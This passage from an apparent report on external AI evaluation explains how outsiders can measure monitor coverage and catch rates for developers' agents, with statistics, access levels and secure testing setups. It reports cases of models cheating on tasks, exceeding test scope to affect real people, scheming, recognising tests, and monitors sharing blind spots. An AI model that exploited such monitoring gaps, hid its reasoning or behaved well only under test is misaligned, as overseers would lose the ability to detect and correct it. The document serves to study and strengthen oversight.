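5. compare the estimate with the developer's figure
6. explain the difference

The example below is invented. A developer reports that its monitors cover 98% of agent activity and catch 90% of the serious misbehaviour in that activity. The monitors would then flag 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, of all serious misbehaviour, so the reported missed share is 11.8%. An outside measurer wants to check that figure.

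### Deciding what to count

"Agent activity" can mean sessions (one agent working on one task), individual actions or computing time, and the choice can change measured coverage a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions, and ten long ones contain half of all the actions. If the monitors skip only those ten, coverage is 99% by session and 50% by action.

The measurer also has to decide which sessions to count. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check coverage of "consequential" activity, which excludes agents that only format documents. Defining "consequential" by what an agent could do is safer than defining it by what the agent did, because nobody has looked at what agents did in the unmonitored sessions. In the example, the population is every session in June in which an agent could run code on the company's servers.

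Here, a session counts as covered if the records show that a monitor read all of it. A session does not count if it was eligible for monitoring but no monitor read it, or if a monitor read only the beginning.

Estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving can depend on the population of models measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

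### A list from somewhere else

The team that runs the monitors knows about the agents connected to them, and perhaps about some others. A complete list of agents has to come from a system that records activity for a purpose other than monitoring, such as the servers that run the models or the billing system that charges each department for computing power.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agents it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident. *Anthropic scanned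 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) notes that this incident dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The gap was discovered before METR had tested anything, because somebody had to assemble records for an outsider. This is a modest argument for asking for lists even when there is no time to check them.

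A sample can also omit a whole category of activity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. An outsider who sampled only chats that the classifiers had scanned might never have found this gap.

### Estimating the missed share

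In the example, the outsider gets a list of June's sessions from the server logs, draws 400 at random and looks each one up in the monitoring records. It finds 340 of them there, so estimated coverage is 85%. The usual 95% error margin for a share p in a random sample of n is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 400, this gives 3.5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many draws.

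To measure the catch rate, the outsider plants 200 harmful actions in otherwise ordinary sessions that the monitors cover. The monitors flag 150 of them, a catch rate of 75%, plus or minus 6 points. Sampling sessions instead would turn up too few real cases. If one session in a thousand contains serious misbehaviour, 400 sessions will probably contain none, and someone would have to read about 200,000 to collect 200.

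The estimated missed share is therefore 1 − 0.85 × 0.75, or about 36%. Its error margin combines the relative errors of the two estimates:

relative error = √((3.5 ÷ 85)² + (6 ÷ 75)²) ≈ 9%

The monitors flag 63.75%, and 9% of that is a little under 6 percentage points, so the missed share is probably between about 31% and 42%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference from the developer's 11.8%.

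The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The list is complete and the draw is random.
- Agents misbehave as often in monitored sessions as in unmonitored ones. If misbehaviour is twice as common in the unmonitored sessions, only 74% of it happens in view of a monitor, and the missed share rises to about 45%.
- The planted actions are about as hard to spot as real ones, and the monitor does not recognise them as tests (a form of evaluation awareness).
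- The 200 test cases are independent of each other. If the outsider really had 20 ideas and wrote ten versions of each, a monitor that misses one version will tend to miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 200 cases are worth only about 36 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to 14.

Suppose the safety team had supplied the list. If it had compiled the list from its monitoring records, every session on it would have a record, and the outsider would find 400 out of 400 no matter how many sessions the monitors had missed. If it had instead used its own inventory of agents, which left out any it did not know about, the outsider might have found 392 and confirmed the 98%. The planted actions would still have revealed the lower catch rate, but the missed share would have come out at 26.5% instead of 36%. In both cases the sampling and arithmetic would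 have been correct, so it would be hard to notice afterwards that the list was incomplete.

### Explaining the difference

Correcting the coverage alone raises the developer's missed share from 11.8% to 23.5%, and correcting the catch rate as well raises it to 36%. Coverage and catch rate each account for about half of the gap, so the outsider has to look into both.

For coverage, the outsider shows the developer the 60 sessions without a full monitoring record. Suppose that 52 of them belong to a research group whose agents the developer never counted. Without those 52, the monitors covered 340 of 348 sessions, or 97.7%, which is almost exactly what the developer reported. The developer counted correctly but left this group out of its population, and it now knows to connect the group to the monitors.

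For the catch rate, the outsider can rerun the developer's own test cases. If the monitors still catch 90% of them, the outsider's cases were harder, and the two sides can argue about which set is more realistic. If the monitors catch fewer, either they have gotten worse since the developer's test or somebody made a mistake in that test.

Sometimes the disagreement is mostly about wording. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, unpublished version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Neither organization had miscounted, but a reader of the public statement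 could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

Another difficulty is that an error margin covers only some of the uncertainty. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent rate of progress on a capability index was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses. It was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. To explain that difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders who measure a missed share should likewise publish the results of other analyses they could reasonably have chosen, because a developer that dislikes the result will work them out.

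### When the sample contains no misbehaviour

Suppose the outsider also reads all 400 sessions and finds no serious misbehaviour. The best single guess at the rate is then zero, but higher rates are still possible. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random sessions contain no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

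Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Four hundred clean sessions are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%. At that rate, a company that runs a million sessions a month could have up to 7,500 sessions with serious misbehaviour each month. The outsider would need 30,000 clean sessions to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

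The rule assumes that the reader recognises misbehaviour every time. A reader who notices only half of it can only rule out rates above 6 ÷ n, or 1.5% in this case. The rule also applies only to misbehaviour that someone looked for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts picked out those with signs of internet access, so it doesn't show that, say, agents quietly falsify test results in fewer than one in a hundred million transcripts (3 ÷ 481 million).

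### Disputes over labels

Reviewers often disagree about whether an action was harmful. For example, they may disagree about whether an agent that deleted a log file was sabotaging the log or tidying up after itself. The answer may depend on what the agent had been told and what it understood. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales, one for deceptiveness and one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded what its user intended. The scales are more informative than a yes or no, but it is difficult to judge from a transcript whether an agent acted knowingly.

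When misbehaviour is rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly all transcripts and still disagree on most of those that either considers harmful. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 transcripts and each marks 20 as harmful, but only ten transcripts are on both lists. They agree on 98% of all transcripts, but on only a third of the 30 that at least one of them marked. If a monitor flagged only the ten shared transcripts, it caught 100% of the harmful cases if only those ten count as harmful, 50% if one reviewer's list is used, and 33% if all 30 count.

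A developer would prefer to publish the 100% figure. Nuclear regulators reduced this problem by adding each disputed scram to their guidance. AI evaluators could do the same, and could have reviewers label transcripts without knowing what the monitor had decided. While the definitions are new, they should probably publish the range as well, because publishing only one number would hide the dispute.

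### How hard to push

The catch rate also depends on how much effort the outsider puts into the attacks. To use invented figures, a monitor might catch 95% of crude sabotage, 75% of attacks that a strong model devised in a day, and 40% of attacks by an expert who had studied the monitor for weeks. All three rates would be correct. The developer can object that no current model attacks like the expert, and the outsider can reply that the next one might. A published catch rate should therefore come with a description of what the attacker knew and how long the attacks took to prepare.

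Ideally, the attacks would be about as good as the model could manage, but it is hard to establish how good that is. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit to the model's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR concluded that it needed more hard tasks to set a limit. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic.

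UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the same difficulty some years ago. AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, tried to draw out models' abilities by rewording instructions, training the models further, giving them additional software and getting round their safeguards. It still thought it had a long way to go before it could say it was close to measuring their full abilities. It also warned that testers will overestimate a model if they refine their methods on the tasks they later use for scoring, so they should use separate tasks for each.

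A misbehaviour rate also depends on how hard the tester pushes the model. A tester who orders a model to reach its goal at any cost will see more sabotage than one who gives it routine work. The first result is evidence of what the model could do under pressure, but only the second is good evidence of how it behaves in routine use. Outsiders need both results, though a company and its critics will each be tempted to quote only the one that suits them.

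### AI graders

No one can read enough transcripts by hand, so outsiders will usually have an AI model do much of the labelling. Even a good AI grader gives a misleading rate when misbehaviour is rare. If ten of 10,000 sessions contain serious misbehaviour, a grader that recognises 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions will flag nine harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones. The flagged share is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

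Someone who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of misbehaviour recognised − false alarm rate)

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the measurer used 1.05% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would fall by more than half. It is better for people to read all 109 flagged transcripts, plus a random sample of the others to check for cases the grader missed. AISI calibrated its AI graders against human experts' scores, but still advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

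Errors that the grader shares with the monitor are more dangerous. Suppose that 100 sessions contain serious misbehaviour and the monitor flags 75 of them. The outsider uses an AI grader to find the harmful sessions, and the grader recognises 80. If the grader is equally likely to recognise the sessions that the monitor flagged and those that it missed, it will find 60 of the 75 flagged sessions and 20 of the 25 missed ones. The estimated catch rate is then 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, which is correct even though the grader overlooked 20 harmful sessions.

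Now suppose the grader comes from the same family of models as the monitor and tends to miss the same cases. It might recognise all 75 cases the monitor flagged but only five of those the monitor missed. It still finds 80, but the estimated catch rate is 75 ÷ 80, or 94%. So it is more important for the grader's mistakes to be unrelated to the monitor's than for them to be few.

Claude has already done the second stage of Anthropic's search through transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. An outsider can use graders from a different developer to reduce shared blind spots, but many models learn from similar data and may still have some in common. Planted actions avoid part of the problem, because the outsider knows which sessions are harmful without asking a grader.

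### What outsiders have measured so far

Very little published work follows this procedure to the end, and most assesses evidence that a developer has produced. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all of which involved more than reading a public document. For its review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received non-public evidence and answers to about two dozen questions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

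In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, from very low to low. It based this rating on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and that known misalignment would do little harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

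The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that private access can change an expert's mind. But Anthropic had evaluated its monitors itself, and the reviewers could not rerun those evaluations, so they could say that the public evidence looked too favourable but not by how much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and did neither.

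METR presented its Frontier Risk Report as a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning AI agents that run inside a company without its permission or control. METR sent questionnaires to the four participating companies and tested some of their internal models. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies also let METR see the models' written reasoning, and each company received a private report.

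METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the report analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. The models cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks, and monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

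The cheating rate is probably close to an independent measurement, since METR ran its own tests. The catch rate is harder to use, because calculating the share of cases that were missed also requires knowing how much real activity the monitors covered.

According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a main aim of the three-week exercise at OpenAI last summer was to estimate how much of the company's agent activity the monitors covered. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that between roughly 75% and 94% of one category of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. If the monitors had read everything eligible and caught 90% of the misbehaviour in it, the missed share for that category would have been between 15% and 33%. The coverage estimate is wide,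 but it is the nearest anyone outside a developer has come to publishing one of the two numbers in the formula.

A misbehaviour rate is easier to obtain, because an outsider can run the tests on its own computers and keep the complete list of runs. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%, but it applies to one challenge under unusual conditions, and AISI had designed the runs to measure hacking ability. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the incident and published their accounts together, which is a sensible way to handle disputed labels.

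No outsider appears to have published both a coverage figure and a catch rate for the same developer and period, using an independent list and its own test cases. So nobody outside the companies can compute a missed share for any of them. One reason is that evaluators have had little time inside the companies. Cotra gives another, which is that companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. If a company has not reported a figure such as 98%, an outsider who measures 85% has nothing to compare it with.

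### Assessing a training run

Apollo Research proposes that outside assessments also examine how a model came to behave as it does. It defines a training-run assessment as a detailed study of the later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict text. The study covers the model versions saved during training, the data and tasks, the scoring, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

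The proposal is aimed at scheming. Tests of a finished model would miss scheming only if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and people cannot follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo expects a model to be clumsier while it is still learning to game its training. It would probably write down some of its reasoning about how to do so, and it would have to misbehave openly a few times to find out what its overseers notice. Apollo estimates a somewhat above 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards, though it is very uncertain about this estimate.

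The first stage needs the least access. An evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on several saved versions of the model and returns the full transcripts. Apollo thinks developers can and should start this now. This would give a rate for each version instead of one for the finished model. Suppose a model reasons about how to please its grader in 1% of tests early in training, 12% in the middle and 2% at the end. The 12% gives the evaluator a reason to ask whether training removed the habit or only taught the model to stop mentioning it, which the final 2% alone would not.

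The evaluator would choose the questions and could label the answers, so this arrangement would be more independent than a review of a risk report. But the developer would still choose the model versions and run the tests, much as a nuclear operator runs its own emergency drills. The two sides could agree in advance which versions to test, for example one after every tenth of training, and the evaluator could repeat a few of the tests itself. Apollo would prefer evaluators to run all the tests so they could follow up on anything odd.

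The next stage is to inspect the training data. A test can show that a model games its training in an artificial scenario, but not whether it did so on the tasks it trained on, where successful gaming would have been rewarded. Apollo suggests starting small, with an old training run or only the data used between two neighbouring versions that behave very differently. Alternatively, the developer could have an AI grade the data using the evaluator's instructions, then share only the scores and perhaps a few of the highest-scoring examples. This keeps most of the data private, but it relies heavily on the AI's grading and on the developer to include all the data.

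A process review would examine the decisions staff made during training. When staff see a model cheating, they may repair the faulty task, go back to an earlier version or add examples of better behaviour, any of which can be reasonable. But if they respond to every alarming line of reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the cumulative effect resembles training the model to hide its alarming reasoning. This is a manual form of Goodhart pressure, and the finished model's test results would not reveal it.

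Apollo proposes that developers keep a log of what staff saw and what they changed, and share it with outside reviewers. An outsider could count the interventions of each kind and compare the log with the saved versions to see whether any interventions are missing from it. Nobody yet knows how many interventions are too many, but Apollo hopes that such records will eventually lead to a measure that companies could report and others could compare.

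## The access an outside measurer needs

An outsider who measures a developer's monitors needs different access from one who measures its models. To estimate the missed share, a measurer needs records of what the company's agents did and a way to plant test actions where the monitors run, but doesn't need access to a model's internals. A measurer who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test may need its internal computations and no activity records. A developer can therefore give extensive access of one kind and still make a particular metric impossible to check by withholding another.

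### Matching access to the metric

| Metric | Access it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A complete list of agent activity from the servers or billing system, and the monitoring records to compare it with | The measurer can only repeat the developer's count |
| Catch rate | A way to plant actions in working sessions, or in a faithful copy, and see which ones the monitors flag | The figure describes an artificial test, not the monitor in use |
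| Rate of covert misbehaviour in tests | The model, its unedited written reasoning, versions saved during training and, if it recognises tests, its internal computations | The rate is probably too low, by an unknown amount |
| Time to notice | Time-stamped system logs, incident reports, and staff who can say when they understood what had happened | The clock starts when somebody opened an incident report, not when the agent escaped |

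Black-box queries are of much use for only one of these metrics, the rate of covert misbehaviour. The others describe the company's systems and staff, which an outsider can't observe by querying a model. The timing of access also matters. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

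Outsiders should also check whether a developer can trust its monitors, as monika_j and Hobbhahn propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor might have the same hidden tendencies as the agents it monitors. To rule that out, outsiders need the same access to the monitor's reasoning and internals as to the agents'.

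Often a developer will open most of its records and keep some closed. Suppose it closes a share r of its agent activity, and the measurer finds coverage c in the rest. Coverage of all activity then lies between

(1 − r) × c and (1 − r) × c + r

The lower figure is right if the monitors read nothing in the closed part, and the upper one if they read everything. In the invented example from June, the outsider measured coverage of 85% and a catch rate of 75%. If the company had kept 8% of sessions closed, coverage could be anywhere from 78% to 86%, and the missed share from 35% to 41%. These ranges do not include sampling error, and a larger sample would not narrow them.

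Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. For the missed share, an auditor could publish 41% as the headline figure. The developer could then lower the figure by giving access to the remaining records, if the monitors do read them.

### What the European access levels cover

The EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January. (Jacob Charnock later led the paper on embedded assessments too.) Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work:

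- **AL1** is black-box access, although it includes more than a customer gets. Evaluators can test versions saved during training and a variant without safety training, read the model's reasoning and switch off the filters around it. They get outline information about training data and safeguards, and at least 20 working days. They will probably find only obvious problems, because no one can try more than a tiny part of the possible inputs.
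- **AL2** adds grey-box access, meaning some of the model's internals. Evaluators see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data to bring out abilities that it hides or refuses to use. The company also describes how it ran its own tests. Results are more reliable, and evaluators can aim their attacks better.
- **AL3** adds white-box access to all the internal computations, along with the filters themselves, full internal test reports and more than 20 working days. It offers the best chance of finding behaviour that never appears in the model's answers.

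The probabilities available at AL2 can save an evaluator a lot of work. If a model would agree to a harmful request one time in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it agree once. But if the decision depends on a single word, such as "yes" or "no", the evaluator can read the 0.1% probability directly. This helps much less with an agent that makes hundreds of decisions during a task.

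Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. In January they thought AL2 was clearly feasible for companies, but no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Practice was well behind even AL1 in how long evaluators had access, since Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

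More access of one kind does not make up for too little of another. An evaluator with all the training data but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. An evaluator who gets access to the model's internals for only five days may not have time to use it.

These levels are designed for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, and they only partly suit risk metrics. An evaluator with full AL3 access could measure how well a filter works and see the threshold that triggers it, but could not calculate coverage, because none of the levels includes records of what the company's own agents have been doing.

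### What the assurance levels can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how confident a reader can be about the company as a whole. They worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the company. Auditors might correctly find that a company's best-known product is under control but not examine an internal tool that has much wider permissions and is not under control. Or they might test a model with settings that differ from those in daily use.

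| Level | Typical access | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks with black-box access, some documents and the company's written assurances | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with some internals, samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | The company's tests give the reported results when repeated, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in systems nobody sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
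| AAL-3, high | Years with full internals, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

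In the June example, the developer reported a missed share of 11.8%, and the better estimate was 36%. Auditors at AAL-1 would probably have accepted the 11.8%, because they take the company's statements largely at face value. Auditors at AAL-2 who attacked the monitors themselves but accepted the company's list of sessions would have estimated 26.5%. Reaching 36% requires a full account of which agents used the company's computers, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to have such an account only at AAL-3 and above. The records of computing use at AAL-2 might have revealed the forgotten research group, but only if somebody had thought to look.

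A long engagement does not necessarily reach a high assurance level. METR's standing arrangement at Anthropic could last as long as an AAL-3 audit, but METR does not have the authority to examine whatever it chooses.

### The case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research bases its case for white-box access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, because a black-box test can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests. Apollo thinks safety training may make this problem worse, since it can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal.

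With access to the internals, an evaluator can try to suppress the model's suspicion and repeat the test. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, its activations. A common way to change what it "believes" about its situation goes like this:

1. Run the model on some prompts that look like tests and others that look like real work, and record the activations.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test".
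3. Run the real test, and at each step replace the activations h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change.
4. Compare the rate of misbehaviour with and without the change.

If misbehaviour rises, the ordinary test probably underestimated it. But the subtraction may also disturb something unrelated, such as how carefully the model reads its instructions, so an evaluator should repeat the test with random directions of the same size and see whether those also raise the rate. The choice of α is also somewhat arbitrary. White-box access gives the measurer a valuable second estimate, with different errors from the first, but it does not reveal the true rate.

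The minimum access on Apollo's list is unedited reasoning, activations, further training, the model's tools, and variants with weaker safeguards. If a company can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do something equivalent. The company could offer this as a switch in the testing interface, without showing anyone the activations. That would be much easier to secure, but the outsider would depend on the developer's choice of v.

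Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This strengthens Apollo's argument for any metric that depends on how a model behaves in a test, but not for coverage.

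### What developers fear

A serious objection to Apollo's requests is the risk of theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the most valuable thing a developer owns, and whoever copies them can run the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, warn that remote evaluators need login credentials, which attackers often steal and which can stay valid for months. An attacker who broke in through a white-box interface might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Even an authorised user can learn things the company wants to hide. Researchers have worked out the internal dimensions of a commercial model from its next-word probabilities.

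Trade secrets are a separate problem and affect different metrics. Someone measuring a missed share does not need the weights but does need agent transcripts. At a company whose agents do research, those transcripts record what the company is working on and what it has learned. Evaluators also pick up unwritten knowledge, such as how engineers approach a problem, and may unintentionally carry it to the next company they assess. But an employee may be free to join a competitor directly, so an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could be the smaller risk.

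Developers also worry that a court could force the disclosure of evaluators' records. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A confidentiality agreement does not normally override such an order, so a company that invites evaluators in may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should promise to tell the developer about any demand for their records and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. This seems sensible, but a company that refuses all evaluation would still be better protected than one that accepts it. Both sides would also still have a reason to write less down, which would make results harder to check.

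The industry's position is cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can keep secrets before they receive any, and that their work complement a developer's internal safety processes without replacing them. It was published in August 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access.

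The main disagreement is about who decides what information evaluators need, since few people would defend giving them more than that. Under the Forum's rule, an evaluator has to justify each item. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators what they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Apollo Research would give outside evaluators whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

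The Forum's rule works badly for coverage, because a developer that trusts its own list of agents, as in the June example, would consider the billing records unnecessary. The rule is easier to defend for weights, because almost no measurement requires an outsider to hold them.

### Rooms, laptops and screened results

Companies already show secrets to people they trust much less than an evaluator. In American patent cases, one side's experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. They can't take copies, and the owner logs every inspection. When two competitors plan to merge, they often exchange sensitive figures in a "clean room", where a separate team can study the data but can't remove it. Banks under inspection by the European Central Bank provide a lockable office and read-only access to their systems.

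An AI developer could combine these methods. Evaluators would work on company laptops in a supervised room, with access only to the systems relevant to the assessment. The company would log what they open, and someone would screen the material they want to take away, as staff do at secure centres for research on medical records.

Screening does little to limit reporting of the missed share, because very little information has to be disclosed. In the June example, the result depends on four numbers: 400 sessions drawn, 340 covered, 200 actions planted and 150 flagged. A developer would find it hard to argue that any of these is a trade secret. A qualitative finding about why a monitor failed needs much more supporting detail, so screening affects it more.

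However, a company that logs everything evaluators do on its laptops also sees their tests. Its staff could tune the monitors to those tests, which would add to the Goodhart pressure on the catch rate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the testing. They also want companies to promise not to keep test material or train on it. Evaluators can put distinctive strings of text in their tests to help show later whether a model was trained on those tests. As a possible compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of a leak.

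### Testing inside a sealed computer

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a technical way to keep each side's secrets from the other. It relies on confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. An evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the tests, and each keeps a hash of it.
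2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and signs a statement that identifies it.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own. The developer then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests, encrypted so that only this program can open them.
4. The evaluator requests measurements through a standard interface, for example how strongly the activations resemble those of a model that suspects a test. The interface returns the analysis but never the weights.
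5. An exit filter compares each result with limits that both sides have agreed, and releases it or holds it back.

The exit filter can protect the weights very well by limiting how much data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. An evaluator who could take out 100 megabytes a day would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to copy all of it. The same limit does little to protect trade secrets, since a valuable training method might fit in a paragraph. It would also hinder some research. If the activations for one word at one point in the model take up 20 kilobytes, the daily allowance covers only 5,000 words. It would be better to analyse the activations inside the sealed area and export one score per transcript.

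This arrangement reduces the trust that each side has to place in the other, but outsiders would still have to trust several things:

- **The chip.** A flaw in the hardware, or a stolen signing key, could make the signed statement worthless.
- **The program.** Somebody competent has to check that it does what both sides think it does.
- **The model.** The chip can prove which file it ran, but not that the company's agents use the same one. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two.
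- **The exit filter.** Badly written rules could allow the developer to hold back an unwelcome result as well as a secret.

The proposal's three ways of setting up the facility distribute this trust differently. It treats the sealed hardware as ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the measurement interface. Anthropic and AISI have tried a related system on sealed chips, though only with small, non-production models. For now, a supervised room is more realistic. Sealed hardware also wouldn't reveal that a list of agent activity was incomplete.

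### Permission to test

Unlike evaluators who work in a supervised room, researchers who test a public product usually have no contract with the developer, and their work can look just like misuse. To measure how often a model will help with sabotage, they have to ask it to help with sabotage, and the developer may close their account or threaten to sue.

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that good-faith testers will not be penalised for their work. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, as long as they follow published rules, report problems responsibly and don't take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could do much of this now, without legislation, by publishing what they permit, naming a contact for reports and promising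 not to retaliate.

Auditors with a contract may need protection as well. A developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and a small non-profit could hardly afford to defend itself. Auditors who fear such lawsuits might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examining. But too much legal protection for auditors might leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm, and Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbour to avoid this.

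A developer's promise not to sue also covers only the developer's own legal claims. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, some runs affected real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic could agree not to sue over an accident like that, but it could not waive the claims of the people and organisations affected.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, after the companies' pledges, and concerns how to make the results of the new access useful. Its title is a good warning, because readers who learn that six evaluators have company laptops still don't know what the evaluators looked at or whether they would have noticed a problem.

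Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability p that a developer's monitoring is poor. An evaluator would discover this with probability q if it were true, and always gives good monitoring a clean report. After a clean report, the probability that the monitoring is poor is

p × (1 − q) ÷ (p × (1 − q) + 1 − p)

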